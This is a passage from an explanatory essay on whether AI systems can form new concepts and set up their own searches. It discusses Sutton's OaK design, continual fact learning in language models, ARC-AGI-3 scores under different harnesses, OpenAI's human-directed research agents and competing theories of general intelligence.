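4. Learn a model of what the solution does. The robot learns, for example, that the option takes about ten seconds and works nine times out of ten.
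5. Plan with the model. "Open the door" is now a single step in a plan to fetch something from the next room.

An option shortens a plan in the same way that a saved fragment shortens a program. If the robot needs 60 small movements to get to the next room, with four choices for each, there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences. If it can get there with six options in a row, each chosen from 20, there are 64 million. The robot can then define new features in terms of the ones it has, so the process could in principle continue without an engineer.

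The design is also meant to make this possible by having every component keep learning and by learning a separate step size for each weight. A weight that already works well could then change slowly while others change fast, which might reduce forgetting. Sutton argued in a 2026 lecture at MIT, reported by The Tech (2026), that the world is too complex for engineers to supply the abstractions in advance, so an agent must find them as it goes. Ellis and colleagues would build in much more than Sutton would.

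OaK is still mostly a plan. In his MIT abstract, Sutton promises an outline of OaK and points to separate pieces of research that contribute to it, but reports no results from a complete agent. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

The first step may be the hardest. A robot with 1,000 features could combine them into nearly half a million pairs, and each new feature would need its own subproblem, practice and model. The five steps include no way to choose which features are worth that effort. Proposing features at random keeps a network able to learn, but it isn't clear that this would produce a concept as useful as "open door" in a reasonable time.

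### Writing facts into a language model

A system that builds up concepts has to keep earlier ones while it learns new ones. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this with invented facts. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on twenty facts, one after another, then asked it new questions about the first nineteen. Some, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen, required the model to combine a fact with something it already knew.

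When the model was trained on each fact by repeating the same statement, it could often recite a fact it had just learned but not use it. After twenty facts, it answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. For a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

The variety mattered mainly in the training for later facts. In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, and tested it on the first:

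| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

This may be partly because repeating one sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples does. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the weight change.

Even when the model could no longer use a fact at all after repetitive training, it still gave the original statement a raised probability, typically keeping about 69% of the increase from training. In about the same share of its wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. It may therefore have kept some trace of the forgotten facts but lost the ability to recall them at the right time, although O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that these facts could be recovered.

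Even the varied training damaged other abilities. Training on twenty facts lowered the model's average score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its score on using unfamiliar facts placed in its prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. Most people could learn twenty facts without getting worse at arithmetic.

Other methods reduce the damage. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing even a small share of old data into the new training substantially reduces forgetting. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original weights frozen and learns small adjustments to the model's internal state. Similar tasks share an adjustment, and training on a new task has to keep the shared adjustment's effects close to what they were. The paper reports less forgetting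 than with strong versions of LoRA, but such adjustments, like constant shifts, rely on features the frozen model already has.

*DYNA* (2026) stores new information in an external network of linked facts instead of training the model further, so nothing the model has already learned is overwritten. The information outlasts the conversation, as LILO's functions and DreamProver's lemmas do, but the model can use it only when the system retrieves it. Storing it doesn't change how the model represents anything else.

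It is less clear whether new concepts in a language model's weights can build on one another. O'Neill and colleagues only asked questions that combined one new fact with older knowledge. A harder test would be to teach the model about Zorvathine, later teach it that a certain valve has a Zorvathine plug, and then ask what happens to the valve at −20 °C. DreamCoder does something similar in code when it sorts a list using a function that it built from others it had learned earlier.

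## Who sets up the search in today's most capable systems

DreamCoder's designers chose the problems from which it learned to sort lists. Hall would have expected this, since he argued in his Foresight Institute post that each new concept needs another set-up. Setting up a search means choosing a problem, a vocabulary for describing it, a way to evaluate candidates and when to stop. If Hall was right, people should still be making most of these choices in 2026, even for systems far more capable than any he had seen. The ARC-AGI benchmarks and OpenAI's report on its own research are good places to check, because both show fairly clearly who made which choices.

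### A game without instructions

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, example grids define the task, and the solver can test any rule it thinks of against them. The second version, from March 2025, has more complicated rules. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games. Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. A language model gets a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning.

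A game might show a blue square, some grey blocks and a yellow ring. The player presses a key and the square moves, so perhaps the goal is to get it to the ring. If it gets there and nothing happens, the player may have guessed the wrong goal, or guessed the right one but missed a step. In the second version, an example would have settled this, but here the player has to think of an experiment.

Trying actions at random is nearly useless. Apart from the easy opening levels, the designers wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The scoring also penalises trial and error. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

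(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as a person, which costs it little, because at that point it could score at most 4%.

Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a system can compare a million plans between two moves without losing any points. A high score therefore means that the system needed little experience of the game, though it may have searched extensively.

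ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person may score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48%.

### What the second harness added

Scores rose quickly. The launch score below comes from the foundation's paper, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores also come from ARC Prize, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

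| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, it found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

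OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

ARC Prize reported results for Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000 for the 55 games in the test. That is still about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

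Memory may also explain why Astra, in the Standard harness, scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting at "none" but only 17.5% at "low". The harness carries a model's written reply over to the next turn but discards its private reasoning. Astra may have done its thinking in the reply at "none", and some of it in private at "low". This is only a guess, but it would help explain why Astra scored 96.7% at "none" with the Provider Adapter. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, that is 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness.

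Whether 99.9% is a fair score depends on what the harness supplies. ARC Prize had tested harnesses that researchers built around a few of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. People had worked out part of the strategy for the first game, and their work didn't carry over to the second. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The Provider Adapter is one of these general settings. It improves a model's memory without supplying a strategy, and people playing the games also remember what they were just thinking. So 99.9% seems better for comparing Astra with people, and 62.7% for comparing it with other companies'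 models.

These were still the latest official scores at the end of October, when EconoTimes (2026) gave the same two figures. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness. A company's own figure is hard to interpret unless the games were private, because ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying moves that people made.

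### When the model makes the next set-up

With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. Its method matters more for Hall's claim than its score. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. In one game, "retract10 to2" meant shortening a mechanism of colour 10 to length 2, and Astra combined such terms into plans.

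ARC Prize also ran Astra in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. One of the games was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It later wrote a second that included the rules of combat and a third that modelled the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

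This is very close to what Hall thought was missing. Each program described the game in certain terms, and when those terms no longer covered what was happening, Astra set up a new search with better ones. AM couldn't do this, and Lenat had to redesign EURISKO's language himself. Astra's approach also resembles the division of labour Chollet proposed, in which learned intuition guides a search over programs, except that here the language model wrote the search programs too.

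It is one example, though, and ARC Prize picked it because it was striking. "Guard" and "patrol" were not new ideas to a model trained on the internet, so Astra may have been choosing among concepts it already had, as LILO did with "vowel". But no programmer had listed those concepts for this game, and Astra had to discover from its own moves that they applied.

Training on similar games could have made this easier. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence of such training for the earlier versions of the benchmark. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's numbers for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

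For the third version, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, but there are still signs of targeted practice. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC Prize's games. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Astra may have had similar practice, but practice on similar games can't supply the particular rules of a private one.

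### Research under human direction

In a game, the designer has already decided that there is something to find and a way to win. In research, someone has to decide which questions are worth asking, and a wrong choice can waste months.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI made the measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

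By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. OpenAI sorted what the agents wrote by type of work, from deciding what to study to reporting the findings. Every type had grown since January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the total.

That share probably understates how much the agents contribute to planning. Choosing which question to study may take a sentence, while the code for the experiment may run to thousands of lines. So planning would be a small part of the text even if the agents did all of it.

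The figures on human help are more informative. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a small correction or a completely new approach, and only a new approach would count as another set-up in Hall's sense. Another AI system judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

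OpenAI's report is consistent with ARC Prize's proposal in *ARC-AGI-3* that today's reasoning models can automate a domain if they already know enough about it and it provides an exact check on their answers. Research code largely meets both conditions, because a program either runs or crashes and an experiment returns a number, but there is no exact check for whether a research question is a good one.

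If people still choose the questions and judge the results, the time they take limits how much agents can speed up the work as a whole. Suppose these tasks take a fifth of the total time, and agents make everything else ten times faster. The work then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only five times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in this way.

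### Who made which choice

| | Problem | Vocabulary | Evaluation | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Designers write the puzzle | The system describes the rule, starting from coloured grids | Designers supply examples and check the answer | Designers limit the guesses |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Designers write the game; the system works out the goal | The system chooses terms, starting from coloured grids and a few actions | The game shows when a level is finished; the system judges anything less | Designers limit the actions |
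| OpenAI's research agents | Researchers set priorities | Agents write most of the detail; researchers choose among ideas | Researchers judge the results | Researchers decide whether to continue |

Astra set up one search after another within a game without help, so Hall's claim no longer holds there, though it still holds for choosing which game to play or which question to study.

A system isn't narrow just because a choice was made for it from outside. In Gordon and desJardins's tiers of search, the top tier always starts with a bias that no higher tier chose. People likewise don't choose the curiosity and senses they are born with. A more useful question is how much new help a system needs for each new problem. Astra played all 55 private games with the same general instructions. OpenAI's agents needed help during most of their longer successful tasks, even though somebody had already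 defined those tasks.

### Is general-purpose search enough?

Wentworth attributes generality to a search process that can take almost any goal and return a plan for it. If a system has such a process, planning should stop being the difficult part once the system understands its situation. Results from the games fit this prediction well. Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need far more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. It found instead that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

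OpenAI's report is also consistent with this. General-purpose search takes a goal as its input, so one would expect agents to carry out research while people still choose the questions. But for the same reason, it doesn't cover the new part of ARC-AGI-3, where Astra had to find the goal before it could plan. Finding the goal can also be called a search, with possible goals as candidates and the end of the level as the test, but the system still needs some idea of what a goal in such a game might be. Astra probably got that idea from training.

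### Does generality come from forming concepts quickly?

On Hall's account, people have general intelligence because they constantly form concepts, and each concept helps with later ones. A system that can do this should solve related problems more easily as it goes on, while one that can't should stall when a problem needs a concept outside its vocabulary.

Astra passes this test within a game, since the later levels require players to combine what they learned in the earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 can't test it across games, because the designers wanted every game to be new. They checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. ARC Prize tried to keep out the kind of shared parts that DreamCoder looks for and saves, so a library of concepts from one game should be of little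 use in the next.

Researchers could test Hall's account by building a hundred games that share mechanics, letting a system keep whatever it learns, and checking whether it needs fewer actions in later games. A model with fixed weights and no saved notes would start each game with the same knowledge. For research projects, his account predicts that people will have to step in mainly when the agents lack an idea the project needs. OpenAI could test this if it sorted its intervention figures by what the person contributed.

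### A mind with many parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought it was a mistake to search for one key to intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a mind as many specialised processes that depend on one another, arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He accuses AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that a single simple process will explain everything. In his view, search trees and neural networks are useful because they work alone and apply to many problems, but that doesn't make them generally intelligent.

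Yudkowsky also explains why evolution took so long to produce general intelligence. Suppose an eye needs five genes, and each occurs independently in 20% of a population. The chance that one animal has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so selection can rarely favour the complete eye. Each part has to spread because it is useful by itself or with parts that are already common. Gradient descent faces the same obstacle in parity problems, where nothing improves until every piece is in place. Yudkowsky concludes that general intelligence appeared only after evolution had built most of the parts for other reasons. Human designers can plan ahead and add several parts at once.

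His account predicts that a system with one part missing will fail in ways that more of the other parts can't fix. The two harnesses provide something like a test. Memory between moves was the missing part, and Astra's maximum reasoning without it scored far below no private reasoning with it. But Astra still scored 62.7%. Yudkowsky's comparison is with a heart, whose removal stops the whole body, and a weaker memory was nothing like that. (The Standard harness did leave Astra its notes, so this was a partial removal.)

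Yudkowsky's view is harder to reconcile with how companies build these models. Nobody designed Astra's concepts and deliberation as separate levels. Companies train one large network on text and then use reinforcement learning, which is much closer to the single general method he warned against. He could still be right about the finished system, because training may have built many specialised parts inside the network. He would then be wrong mainly about how much of that structure people have to design. For AI research, his account suggests looking for a particular ability that people now supply, such as judging whether a result matters, and gives reason to doubt that faster coding will replace it.

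### Are people general at all?

All three accounts try to explain why people are general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are instead specialists who adapt very well within the range of tasks that mattered for survival. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better. People call him good at chess because they compare him with other people.

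Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right, but the same limit applies to every finite learner, including a program that only plays chess. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, a count of all possible problems doesn't show how well a learner does on the problems it actually faces. People do far better on those than a chess program does, and the other accounts try to explain that difference.

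Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is more convincing than this argument. They want to replace generality with adaptability, measured by how fast a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. Chollet's measure is very similar, but they call his definition inconsistent because he considers human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Much of that dispute is about the word "general", which they think matters because it affects what researchers try to build.

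They also expect specialised systems to beat general ones when both have the same resources. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network that partly supports this view. The network has 75 million weights, and it took little more than four hours on one processor to train it and generate its answers. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it and trained it on altered copies of the examples. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI, but only about 17% from the second. Claude Opus 5, a general model, scored 97.5% and 90.4% on ARC Prize's tests of the two versions. The small network needed remarkably little computing, but people had chosen its speciality, and it adapted poorly when the puzzles became harder.

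Astra succeeded by Goldfeder and colleagues' standard, because it adapted to each new game faster than people usually did. But its results don't show that people are general, because ARC Prize chose games within human range. It limited them to ideas that people pick up early in life, such as objects, simple geometry and gravity, and then dropped any game that fewer than two testers could finish. Games set on a four-dimensional grid would be a better test, because a computer can represent such a grid as easily as a flat one, while people can't picture it. If Astra learned those games as quickly as the others, it would be adaptable beyond the range that evolution gave us. If it struggled as people do, it may have picked up our specialization by learning from our text.
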